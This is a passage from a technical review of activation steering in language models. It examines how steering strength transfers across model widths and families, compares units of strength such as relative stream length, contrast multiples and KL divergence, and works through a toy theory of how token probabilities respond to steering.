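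Suppose the cap is 4. Four neurons could each read the direction with *c* = 1, and a push of length 0.5 would then change their inputs by 0.5 at any width, as the fixed-length rule predicts. Or all 4,096 neurons could read it weakly, with *c* = 1/32 each, and the same change would take a push of length 16. At width 8,192, the same cap leaves each neuron with *c* of about 1/45, so the push has to grow to about 22.6, as the fixed-fraction rule predicts. Different behaviours could therefore follow different rules. The fixed-length rule should hold for a concept that a handful of neurons detect, and the fixed-fraction rule for one that the whole layer shares.

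The direct test is to sweep strength for one behaviour on two models that differ only in width, then plot the scores first against relative strength and then against the length of the push divided by the measured background variation along the steering direction. Inference-time intervention already uses this second unit for attention heads. The two models' curves line up in the first plot if the fixed-fraction rule holds, and in the second if the fixed-length rule holds.

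Doubling the width is a poor test because it separates the predictions by a factor of only 1.41. Xenos and colleagues tested relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which could hardly distinguish 0.25 from 0.18. Going from width 1,024 to 16,384 would be a much better test. If the best relative strength were 0.25 on the narrow model, it would be 0.25 on the wide model under one rule and 0.06 under the other.

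Checking whether the difference-of-means vector grows with width is not a reliable substitute for the sweep, because sampling noise also grows as √*d*. Suppose the concept has a true vector of length 8 at both widths, and the individual differences between paired prompts have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. An average over 50 pairs then contains noise of length 9.1 at width 4,096 and 12.8 at width 8,192. The length of the measured vector would grow from 12.1 to 15.1 even though the true vector had not changed in length. Using more pairs reduces the noise, and computing the vector separately on two halves of the data would reveal it.

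Real activations also don't fit the simple picture behind both rules, in which the coordinates are independent random numbers of one fixed size. If they did, the length of the stream would vary by only about 1% between tokens at width 4,096. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured variation of around 10–15% in intermediate layers. They also found that Gemma's activations were far from equal in length, which they attribute to its extra normalization after each block. Their probing experiment gives some support to measuring strength relative to length. Linear classifiers identified concepts about as well when every activation was scaled to the same length, and could not identify any of them from length alone. The information about a concept thus seems to lie in the direction of the stream, and relative strength measures how far a push turns that direction.

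### Steering as a small weight update

If steering is a kind of weight update, then muP might apply to it directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write a layer as a matrix *W* and a bias *b*, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output. Steering turns

*Wh* + *b* into *Wh* + (*b* + *mv*)

where *m* is the strength. In this form, steering is a change to the bias, while ordinary fine-tuning changes *W* as well.

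muP has a rule for biases. As Fan and colleagues summarize it, parameters that form a vector keep a constant learning rate as width grows. A fixed number of Adam steps therefore moves every entry of a bias by an amount that does not depend on width, and the whole bias by a length proportional to √*d*. If a steering vector stands in for a trained change to a bias, its length should grow in the same way, which is the fixed-fraction rule.

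Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to weight matrices. They study the gated feed-forward block found in most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

GLU(*h*) = *W*_d (*φ*(*W*_g *h*) ⊙ *W*_u *h*)

Here *φ* is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The comparison has three steps:

1. *Change the activation.* Replacing *h* with *h* + Δ*h* changes the inner products by *W*_gΔ*h* and *W*_uΔ*h*.
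2. *Change the weights.* Updating the two inner matrices changes the same products by (Δ*W*_g)*h* and (Δ*W*_u)*h*. To first order, these changes pass through the rest of the block in exactly the same way.
3. *Account for the outer matrix.* Updating *W*_d adds a term that no first-order expansion of the steered block contains. Steering after the block can supply it, because a vector added there goes straight into the output.

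Adila and colleagues also note that the feed-forward output accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a layer's output in a Llama model, so they steer the full residual stream at the end of every layer. Their interventions are small trained networks that compute a different shift for each input. Averaged over tasks and models, these came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training at most 0.04% of the parameters. A simpler version, which trains one fixed vector per layer, is closer to ordinary steering. On average, it fell short of full fine-tuning by 2.6 percentage points on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.7 points on an 8-billion-parameter one.

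The equivalence suggests that steering strength should grow in proportion to √*d*, as the fixed-fraction rule also predicts. A muP training step changes each coordinate of the residual stream by an amount that does not depend on the width *d*, so fine-tuning shifts activations by a distance proportional to √*d*. A steering vector that reproduces this shift has to grow at the same rate.

The equivalence holds for small changes, but Adila and colleagues warn that it may fail for large ones. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, Xu and colleagues measured a model's preference for the steered concept separately from its ability to produce a valid answer. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then flattened. Validity was highest near zero strength and declined on either side. A first-order argument applies to the linear part of the preference curve. But someone searching for the best strength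 increases it until the loss of validity outweighs the gain in preference, and this may well happen beyond the linear part.

A test on four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supports the first-order picture for trained interventions. Adila and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear interventions on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The two performed about equally at 1.7 billion parameters and above. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, performance dropped and became more variable as the interventions gained capacity, so the smallest model was the least reliable guide to the larger ones. The team did not test whether settings transfer between models, and searched five learning rates afresh for every configuration.

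### Scaling theory for trained steering vectors

The closest published counterpart to muP for steering is a theory of how to train the vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen and trains both a steering direction *v* and the factor *α* that multiplies it. Earlier work trained only the direction and then searched for the best factor for each vector.

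They let the width go to infinity and impose two conditions. The coordinates of the push *αv* must keep a constant size, and so must each part of the change that a training step makes to it: the part due to the factor, the part due to the direction and the part due to both together. With Adam as the optimizer, these conditions lead to

*η*_α · *η*_v = constant

where *η*_α and *η*_v are the learning rates of the factor and the direction. If one is higher, the other must be proportionally lower. The starting values of *α* and of the coordinates of *v* must also grow no faster with width than the corresponding learning rates.

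The equation leaves a choice open, and Bao and colleagues settle it with a common way of initializing weights. They start the direction's coordinates at a size proportional to 1/√*d*, which gives the vector a constant length, and the factor at *β*√*d*, where *β* is a constant to tune. This keeps the relative strength of the starting push constant. Going from width 4,096 to 8,192 multiplies the starting factor and its learning rate by 1.41, and divides the direction's learning rate by 1.41.

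This isn't evidence for the fixed-fraction rule, because the theory assumes that the coordinates of the push keep a constant size, just as muP assumes it for activations. Bao and colleagues derive how to train a vector that meets this condition, and their experiments test whether the resulting recipe trains well.

Joint training does well on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers and is scored from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 2B, vectors from earlier studies scored 0.07 when trained with a fixed factor of 1, and 0.66 when trained with randomly sampled factors, followed by a search for the best one. Joint training scored 0.74 without a later search. On Gemma 2 9B, the three scores were 0.02, 0.79 and 0.82.

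Bao and colleagues searched for the constants again on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, using three concepts, so they did not test transfer across model sizes. Their chosen settings still give a rough indication of how well the constants would have transferred. We can calculate the size of each coordinate of the initial push from the starting values. This size should be the same in every model if the constants transfer and the models' activations have similar sizes. The table gives this size, followed by the learning rate of the factor. The preference loss rewards the model for favouring a steered answer over a neutral one.

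| Steered tokens and training loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, language modelling | 2.0; 1.0 | 5.7; 0.1 | 1.0; 0.1 |
| All tokens, preference | 2.0; 0.1 | 5.7; 0.1 | 1.0; 0.01 |
| Four prompt tokens, language modelling | 11.3; 10 | 5.7; 0.1 | 5.7; 10 |
| Four prompt tokens, preference | 11.3; 20 | 11.3; 20 | 2.8; 10 |

The two Gemma models share both settings only in the bottom row. In the row above it, their learning rates differ by a factor of 100. These results are no evidence for transfer and only weak evidence against it, because a search on three concepts is noisy, several combinations may have performed almost equally well, and training can correct a poor starting value. The grid was also too coarse to confirm the width correction, since neighbouring values of *β* differed by a factor of 2 and doubling the width calls for a correction of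 only 1.41.

The method saves work across concepts instead. Once someone has tuned the constants for one layer of one model, the method gives a factor for every further vector at that layer without a search. Bao and colleagues estimate that the extra tuning takes up to 768 runs and that each search would have tried 14 factors, so the method saves runs overall after about 55 vectors.

Bao and colleagues conclude that their theory does not help to choose a factor for vectors that researchers extract instead of train, such as differences of means. The vector's coordinates and the factor both keep a constant size as width grows, so the theory doesn't determine the factor's value, and they consider a search inevitable. This may be too pessimistic, because muP doesn't determine the value of a learning rate either. It gives a scaling rule, and a search on a small model supplies the constant. Similarly,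 if an extracted vector's coordinates and the required push both keep a constant size, the best factor on a small model is a prediction for a larger one. Bao and colleagues leave a principled choice of factor for extracted vectors to future work.

### Where the analogy fails

Like learning-rate transfer, both width rules depend on a controlled family of models, because they assume that *r* is the same in the small and the large model. Good evidence supports this assumption when researchers control the training. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image networks and transformers at many widths under muP. Networks that were wide enough gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples, and the distributions of their activations matched. In transformers, the attention patterns and the feature kernels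 of the feed-forward blocks also converged.

A feature kernel contains, for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their activations divided by the width. Kernels matter here because they determine the length of a difference-of-means vector. Write *K* for the kernel, averaged over pairs of texts with (+) or without (−) the behaviour. Expanding the square gives

‖*v*‖² / *d* = *K*(+, +) + *K*(−, −) − 2*K*(+, −)

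If the kernel converges as width grows, so does the right-hand side. Unless its limit is zero, the vector's length grows as √*d*, and its ratio to the length of the stream becomes constant. So the findings of Vyas and colleagues favour the half of the fixed-fraction rule that concerns the vector, at least in a muP family. They don't address how large a push later layers need, which is the other half of the rule.

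The agreement also had limits. A width of 128 was enough for image networks on a simple task, but transformers needed a width of around 4,000 to stay consistent through a single pass over Wikitext-103, a modest collection of Wikipedia articles. Narrow language models fell behind wide ones as training went on, and the width needed for agreement kept rising. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not close the gap, so repeating a steering search on several small models might not bring the results closer to a large model's either. Vyas and colleagues stress that their claim holds for a fixed training time, and developers train released models for far longer than one pass over Wikitext-103.

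Released models of one family offer a much less controlled comparison, because each size is a separate training run and developers may change the data, learning rate, weight decay or length of training between sizes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.61 and models with random weights scored 0.86, so training had made them less alike. This shows that shared architecture and exposure to similar text are not enough to produce matching activations, although the comparison does not isolate width.

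Activation sizes can differ between released models by far more than any width rule predicts. Earlier researchers trained vectors with factors sampled randomly from 2 to 20 on the Gemma 2 models, while Bao and colleagues used factors from 20 to 200 when they applied the same method to Qwen2.5 32B. A √*d* rule would explain this tenfold difference only if one model were a hundred times as wide as the other. On the Qwen model, factors from 60 to 600 gave a score of only about 0.41, whereas factors from 20 to 200 reached 0.80 in the final evaluation.

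Measuring a model's activations can correct for such differences even when theory can't predict them. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) steers with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into separate features. In Gemma 3 1B, the average active feature had a value of about 280, roughly 160 times as large as in GPT-2 or Pythia-70M. In one example, a fixed strength of 5 had no visible effect on the topic of Gemma's text. Setting the strength in proportion to the measured feature values recovered 93–99% of the effect of a full search in all four model families. This formula converts strength between models, but it requires a measurement on the new model and has no term for width.

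Steering also lacks the feedback that training has. An optimizer computes a new gradient at every step, so later steps can partly correct one that went too far, whereas a steering vector is an average computed in advance and isn't adjusted in response to its effect. muP can also rely on some alignment between a weight update and the activations the weights are applied to. A difference of means captures how the model's activations differ between two sets of texts, but later layers may respond to only part of that difference, and that part could change with model size. On AxBench, extracted vectors scored 0.30 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.32 on Gemma 2 9B, less than half the scores of trained vectors, so a rule that suits trained vectors may not suit extracted ones.

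It is also unclear what to hold constant. A learning rate is tuned to minimize one loss, but a steering score combines a wanted effect with unwanted damage, and the two may follow different rules. Suppose the behaviour needs a push of length 16 at any width, while the text breaks down once the push exceeds 37.5% of the stream's length. At width 4,096, any push between 16 and 24 works. At width 8,192, the range is 16 to 34, and both width rules give a usable setting. Now suppose the reverse, that the behaviour needs 25% of the stream's length and the text breaks down at a length of 24. At width 8,192, the usable range is then only 22.6 to 24, and a push of 16, which worked at width 4,096, is too weak. A conversion rule for steering may therefore need two measurements, one for the effect and one for the damage.

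Finally, the best strength is not guaranteed to converge as width grows. Hayou's proof that the best learning rate converges in linear networks relies on the whole loss curve converging. The equivalent condition for steering is that the curve of score against relative strength approaches a fixed shape. This is plausible for a muP family whose outputs and kernels converge, but no theorem proves it, and a released model family may not meet those conditions.

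One way to test this would be to build the wide model from the narrow one. *μpscaling small models* (2026) gives rules for widening a trained network and continuing its training under muP, with learning rates and other settings converted from the original. An experimenter could sweep steering strength on the small model, widen it, train it further and sweep again. If the widening simply copies every coordinate, the fixed-fraction rule holds exactly immediately after widening, because doubling the width makes both the stream and the steering vector √2 times as long. The sweep after further training is therefore the informative one, because training can change how the model uses its new coordinates.

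## Does the same strength mean the same thing in two models?

Because activation sizes differ so much between released models, a raw strength that steers one model well can leave another almost unchanged.

Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used features from sparse autoencoders to steer two models of similar size towards emotions such as awe and horror. Llama 3.1 8B took coefficients of 8 to 14, and Gemma 2 9B took 200 to 1,200. Their steering formula divides each feature vector by its length, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector in both models. They attribute the gap mainly to a difference in convention, since Gemma's autoencoder stores every feature as a vector of length one, while Llama's vectors have lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. But that difference could account for a factor of about two at most, and the formula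 already removes its effect.

The length of the residual stream explains much more. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards saying that they cannot answer a question. They measured the median length of the stream at the last prompt token, then chose a relative strength for each model.

| Model | Layer | Length of the stream | Chosen relative strength | Length of the push |
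|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 | 35.1 | 0.65 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 74.8 | 0.50 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 269.9 | 0.65 | 175.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 60,779 | 0.05 | 3,039 |

Dividing Presa and Oliveira's coefficients by these lengths gives relative strengths of roughly 1.0 to 1.7 for Llama and 0.7 to 4.4 for Gemma 2. These ranges overlap, whereas the raw ranges were separated by a factor of at least 14. The Llama figures are approximate because Presa and Oliveira steered two layers later, where the stream may be longer.

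Width cannot explain why Gemma 2 9B's stream is 34 times as long as Llama 3.1 8B's. Gemma has 3,584 coordinates and Llama has 4,096, so √*d* scaling would make Gemma's stream slightly shorter. The typical coordinate, *r* in the width rules, is about 4.5 in Gemma and 0.13 in Llama.

### Why the lengths differ

In a pre-norm model, the overall length of the stream is close to arbitrary. Suppose we multiply every token's starting vector and everything the blocks write by 100. Each block normalizes the stream before using it, so it works with the same values as before, and the model's final output doesn't change. But the stream is now 100 times as long, so a push of length 5 that was half the stream's length is now 0.5% of it and does almost nothing.

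A difference of means also becomes 100 times as long in the rescaled model, so its multiplier stays the same if the vector isn't normalized, whereas a vector of length one needs a multiplier 100 times as large. Raw strengths therefore transfer less reliably between models for sparse-autoencoder features and other fixed-length vectors than for ordinary contrastive activation addition.

Training and design both affect how long the stream becomes. Each layer adds a vector to the stream, and the direction of that vector affects how fast the stream grows. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the new length is 10.2. If the added vector points the same way as the stream, the new length is 12. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) identifies additions that align with the stream as a cause of growth and removes them by making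 each layer's output perpendicular to its input. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation lengths rose exponentially with depth in every model tested, with different patterns even within one family.

The stream's length can grow abruptly between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and about 188 at layer 24. The experiment used the same grid of coefficients, from 0 to 20, at every layer, and the text became incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the longer stream, which it says made each coefficient act about 2.5 times as forcefully. That explanation holds only if the code multiplies the coefficient by the stream's length. The paper's formula doesn't, so under it a push of 20 would be 27% of the stream's length at layer 22 and only 11% at layer 24. Readers who want to reuse the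 coefficients would need to know whether the code included that multiplication.

Gemma models also start with a larger residual-stream norm than Llama models. Gemma's code multiplies each token's embedding by √*d*, where *d* is the model's width, and Llama's code does not. At a width of 3,584, this factor is about 60.

The placement of normalization also affects the stream's length, but does not determine it alone. Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each block. Kim and colleagues measured slower growth with this design, yet Gemma 3 has by far the longest stream in the table. One possible reason is that normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, or gain, and large gains can make a block's output large. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that removing the output normalization from Gemma makes the stream collapse, which suggests that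 this step helps set the stream's scale.

Finally, an activation's length is not spread evenly over its coordinates (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026), and a few very large ones can make up most of it. Some tokens also have far longer activations than others. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* found that the first token's activation at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B was 11 times the usual length.

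### Units of strength

Let *p* be the length of the vector that steering adds. There are several ways to express *p* so that it might mean the same thing in two models:

- *Fraction of the stream*, or relative strength: *p*/‖*h*‖, where ‖*h*‖ is the typical length of the stream.
- *Multiple of the natural contrast*: *p*/‖*v*‖, where *v* is the unscaled difference of means. A value of 1 moves an activation as far as the average distance between texts with and without the behaviour.
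- *Standard deviations along the direction*: *p*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of ordinary activations projected onto the steering direction, as in inference-time intervention.
- *Change in output*: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, *P*, and with it, *P*′:

KL = Σ *P*(*t*) · log(*P*(*t*)/*P*′(*t*))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *t*, and the experimenter averages it over a set of prompts. To match two models, the experimenter adjusts the push in the second until its KL divergence equals the first model's. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of *p*, so one or two trial pushes are usually enough to find the right length.

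The example below converts a push of length 10 from a small model to a large one. In the small model, the stream has length 100, the contrast has length 20 and *σ* is 5. In the large model, these values are 300, 50 and 20. A push of 10 causes a KL divergence of 0.04 in the small model and 0.01 in the large one.

| Unit held constant | Value in the small model | Push in the large model |
|---|---|---|
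| Raw length | 10 | 10 |
| Fraction of the stream | 0.1 | 30 |
| Multiple of the contrast | 0.5 | 25 |
| Standard deviations | 2 | 40 |
| KL divergence | 0.04 | 20 |

Each row is a valid conversion, but the results differ by a factor of four. The right choice depends on what the later layers respond to, which only a steering experiment can determine.

KL divergence comes closest to measuring an effect, but it counts every change in the output, including damage, so a random vector can produce the same divergence as a useful one. KL divergence is also hard to compare between model families that use different tokenizers. The other units need only recorded activations, though *σ* depends on the texts used to measure it. If half of those texts show the behaviour, the difference between the two halves makes *σ* larger.

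The first two units are linked by a simple exchange rate:

fraction of the stream = multiple of the contrast × ‖*v*‖/‖*h*‖

In *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), one unit of stream length was about seven times as large as one unit of contrast at layers 22 to 24. The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Zhou computed a "fear" direction from unrelated emotional scenes. At those layers, the stream had an average length of 244 to 391, and the direction had a length of 33 to 59.

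A strength of half a contrast raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%. Stronger pushes quickly broke the model, and its accuracy on an emotion-recognition test, averaged over the classes, fell from 61% without steering to 34% at one contrast and 37% at two. The same useful push can be written as 0.5 of the contrast or about 0.07 of the stream. Zhou rejects the stream as a unit because a strength of 1 would push activations far outside their normal range, but that problem comes from reusing a number after changing the unit. The grid of strengths also has to change with the unit. The first nonzero value in Xenos and colleagues' grid, 0.1 of the stream, would be about 0.7 of a contrast here, so the grid would skip the strength that worked.

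A badly scaled grid can also make steering look ineffective on a model. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) steered eleven Qwen and Gemma models towards the right category of disease when they read hospital discharge notes. Every model had the same raw grid, with positive strengths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. All six Gemma models did best at 100, the top of the grid, while four of the five Qwen models did best at 30 or less. The Gemma models also gained less from steering, but they might have gained more at higher strengths.

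In a second experiment, the models wrote out a diagnosis. At the steered layer, the typical contrast between disease categories had a length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. A raw strength that steered Qwen was only 0.02 of the contrast in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, about as many as a random vector did (12). At 0.55 of the contrast, a value that also worked on Qwen, 118 of Gemma's answers changed and the share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points. That gain could still be chance (*p* = 0.08), but the steering was clearly having an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers changed, so that readers can tell whether a behaviour resists steering or the steering was too weak.

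### Which length to divide by

Researchers who express strength as a fraction of the stream's length measure that length in different ways. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own length, Lim and colleagues use one median per layer, and others use the mean. These usually give similar results. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recorded the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 14.6% of their mean in every model. Lim and colleagues found that the mean and the median differed by about 1% at the layers they steered.

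The first token is the main exception. If its activation is 11 times as long as the others, including it in a 20-token prompt raises the mean length by 50% but barely changes the median. With per-token scaling, the first token would receive a push 11 times as long as the others.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scales the steering vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer. This makes their coefficients comparable at that layer but not across layers or models, so the paper reports the relative strength beside the raw coefficient, and readers can convert between the two.

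### The Gemma 3 exception

Expressing strength in relative terms brought the settings for four of Lim and colleagues' models close together, at 0.50 to 0.65, but Gemma 3 12B needed 0.05. The grid used for the other models did not suit Gemma 3, so the team tested lower values on it. To choose a layer, they tried relative strengths of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the other models, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on Gemma 3. To choose the final strength, they tried seven values from 0.2 to 1.1 on the others and seven from 0.01 to 0.1 on Gemma 3. Using Llama's setting of 0.65 on Gemma 3 would have made the push 13 times as long as it needed to be.

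Lim and colleagues attribute the smaller grid to Gemma 3's very long stream. Relative strength already divides by the stream's length, so length alone can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that much of the length comes from a few large coordinates that hardly vary and have little to do with the behaviour.

Suppose the useful part of a stream has length 10 and a push of length 5 works well, a relative strength of 0.5. Now add one coordinate that always equals 99.5. The total length becomes about 100, so the same push has a relative strength of 0.05. The next block can process the useful part much as before if its learned gains shrink the large coordinate and amplify the others. The natural contrast doesn't change, because a constant coordinate cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The standard deviation along the steering direction doesn't change either.

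This would account for a tenfold drop like the one in Gemma 3, but it remains a hypothesis because Lim and colleagues did not report individual coordinates. The spike at the first token is not the cause, since they measured the last token of the prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result offers some support, because 0.55 of a contrast worked on both a Qwen model and a smaller Gemma 3 model. A direct test would be to leave out the largest coordinates when calculating length and check whether Gemma 3's best relative strength moves closer to those of the other models.

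### Do the Qwen3 models follow either width rule?

Models within one family have more similar designs and training recipes, so an effect of width should be easier to see. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured the exchange rate ‖*v*‖/‖*h*‖ in the Qwen3 models while testing whether larger models are easier to steer. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activation on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and the mean activation on neutral sentences.

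The ratio varied between 0.12 and 0.27, rising and falling with no clear dependence on model size. A raw coefficient of 1 therefore gave a push of 12% of the stream's length in one model and 27% in another. Wu and colleagues say they divide by the stream's length because it grows with model size, but it did not grow steadily in their Qwen3 measurements.

The published configurations of the five models in their main steering comparison give these widths:

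| Qwen3 model | Width | √*d*, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,024 | 1.00 |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 1.41 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 1.58 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 2.00 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 2.24 |

Width alone cannot explain how the ratio varies across the five models. If the vector and the stream both grew as √*d*, as the fixed-fraction rule assumes, the ratio would be the same in all five. If only the stream grew, the ratio would fall steadily as width increased, and the largest model's ratio would be 45% of the smallest model's. The lowest ratio, 0.12, happens to be 44% of the highest, 0.27, but the ratio did not fall steadily.

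The models differ in depth as well as width, with between 28 and 40 layers, and each was trained separately. The vectors are also noisy because each concept had only about three to eight sentences, and noise that grows with width can hide a true vector of constant length.

Because the ratio varies, Wu and colleagues conclude that raw coefficients are not comparable across models. That is true if equal strength means an equal fraction of the residual stream. But their raw coefficient multiplies an unscaled difference of means, so it is already a multiple of the natural contrast. The two units differ by a factor of up to 2.25 within one model family, but the measurements don't show which better predicts the effect on behaviour. Wu and colleagues caution that an equal fraction of the stream does not guarantee an equal effect. The ratio also doesn't show how large a push is needed at the later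 layers.

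## Is there one best relative strength?

Normalizing strength helps with transfer only if models respond to the same normalized value in the same way. To judge that, we need to know how a model's output changes as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape of this relationship for a simplified language model and then looked for it in eleven real ones.

### A model simple enough to solve

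The simplified model replaces the transformer with a lookup table and one matrix. Each context, meaning the text so far, has its own vector *h*, and a matrix *W* turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivation assumes that:

- every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept;
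- a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other, and nothing else about the context affects its probability;
- training has worked perfectly, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real text mixes concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. Their simplifying assumptions isolate the effect of steering strength.

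Steering adds *αv* to *h*, where *v* is an unscaled difference of means. Since only a matrix and the softmax follow, the effect is to multiply each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescale the total to 1:

*P*_α(*z*) = *P*(*z*) · e^(*αM*(*z*)) / Σ *P*(*z*′) · e^(*αM*(*z*′))

A token's log-odds, *M*(*z*), is its average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. If a word is 20 times as likely after joyful text as after other text, its *M* is log 20, or about 3. Under the assumptions, *M* is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

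To illustrate the formula, suppose we steer towards joy with a vocabulary of only four words, and *M* is 3 for "joyful", 2 for "happy", 0 for "table" and −1 for "grim".

| Strength *α* | joyful | happy | table | grim | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 28.5% | 57.9% | 0.7% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 39.9% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

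As steering strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the average *M* of the model's output, and that average rises as steering favours tokens with a high *M*. At a strength of about 1.7, the average passes 2, which is the *M* of "happy", and from then on "happy" loses probability to "joyful". Most tokens rise and fall in this way, but those with the highest *M* gain at every strength and those with the lowest lose at every strength. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it.

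The combined probability of the joy words never falls as strength increases. It follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near 100%. The concept's log-odds rise at a rate equal to the gap between the average *M* inside the concept and the average outside it. If that gap were constant, the curve would be an exact logistic function. In practice the gap changes with strength, which stretches some parts of the curve and compresses others.

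Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure of this is cross-entropy, the loss that training minimizes. For small strengths,

increase in loss ≈ ½ · Var(*M*) · *α*²

where Var(*M*) is the variance of *M* over the tokens that the unsteered model would predict, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to *α* because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so a small step in any direction barely changes it. The concept's probability, by contrast, starts rising in proportion to *α*. In the toy example, raising *α* from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in joy words, from 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, but more than quadruples the added loss, from 0.0018 to 0.0078. A little steering is therefore cheap, and each further increment costs more than the one before.

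The square law applies only near zero. A real transformer normalizes the residual stream before producing its output. Its later blocks also normalize their inputs, which limits how much they can add to the stream in response. Once *αv* is much longer than everything else in the stream, normalization leaves little except the direction of *v*. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then approaches a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt, so the loss levels off.

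### What the formula implies for transfer

The response depends on the product *αM*, and *M* comes entirely from the model's own predictions. The formula for *P*_α does not include the model's width or the length of its stream. Two models that made identical predictions would therefore respond identically to the same *α*, even if one had a stream a hundred times as long. In the simplified model, steering strength transfers when measured as a multiple of the natural contrast, not as a fraction of the stream.

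A larger model may make sharper predictions, but this has a limited effect on *M* because *M* is a logarithm. If "joyful" is 20 times as likely after joyful text in a small model and 40 times as likely in a large one, *M* rises from 3.0 to 3.7. The same *α* then affects that word in the large model as much as a 23% larger *α* would in the small one.

Because of normalization, the length of the stream determines how long a push must be to drown out the prompt. The useful effect may therefore scale with the contrast, and the eventual collapse with the stream's length. The ratio between the two lengths varies enough to matter even within one model family. In Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 measurements, the contrast ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, so a setting moved between those models can't keep both the same multiple of the contrast and the same fraction of the stream's length.

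The best strength also depends on the prompt. If the two joy words start out ten times as rare in the toy example, with "table" taking up the difference, "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.5 instead of 1.7. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt. So a single setting for a whole model is a compromise between prompts, and a different set of test questions could change the best setting.

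### Where real models follow the theory

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and included members of the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they computed the average activations for 500 generated texts that expressed it and for 500 that did not, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at every token of the prompt.

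Individual token probabilities rose and fell as predicted across models and concepts, most clearly when the team steered middle or late layers. At a strength of 200, a few tokens dominated the output, and many of them fit the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. The loss on a million tokens of web text also matched expectations in every model. It was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at high strengths.

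According to the theory, the tokens with the highest *M* should dominate at high strengths. This held for steering at the last layer but generally not at intermediate layers. Later layers evidently change which tokens steering favours, so we can't predict the effect of steering at an intermediate layer from *M* alone. This weakens the case for the contrast as a universal unit, since people usually steer intermediate layers.

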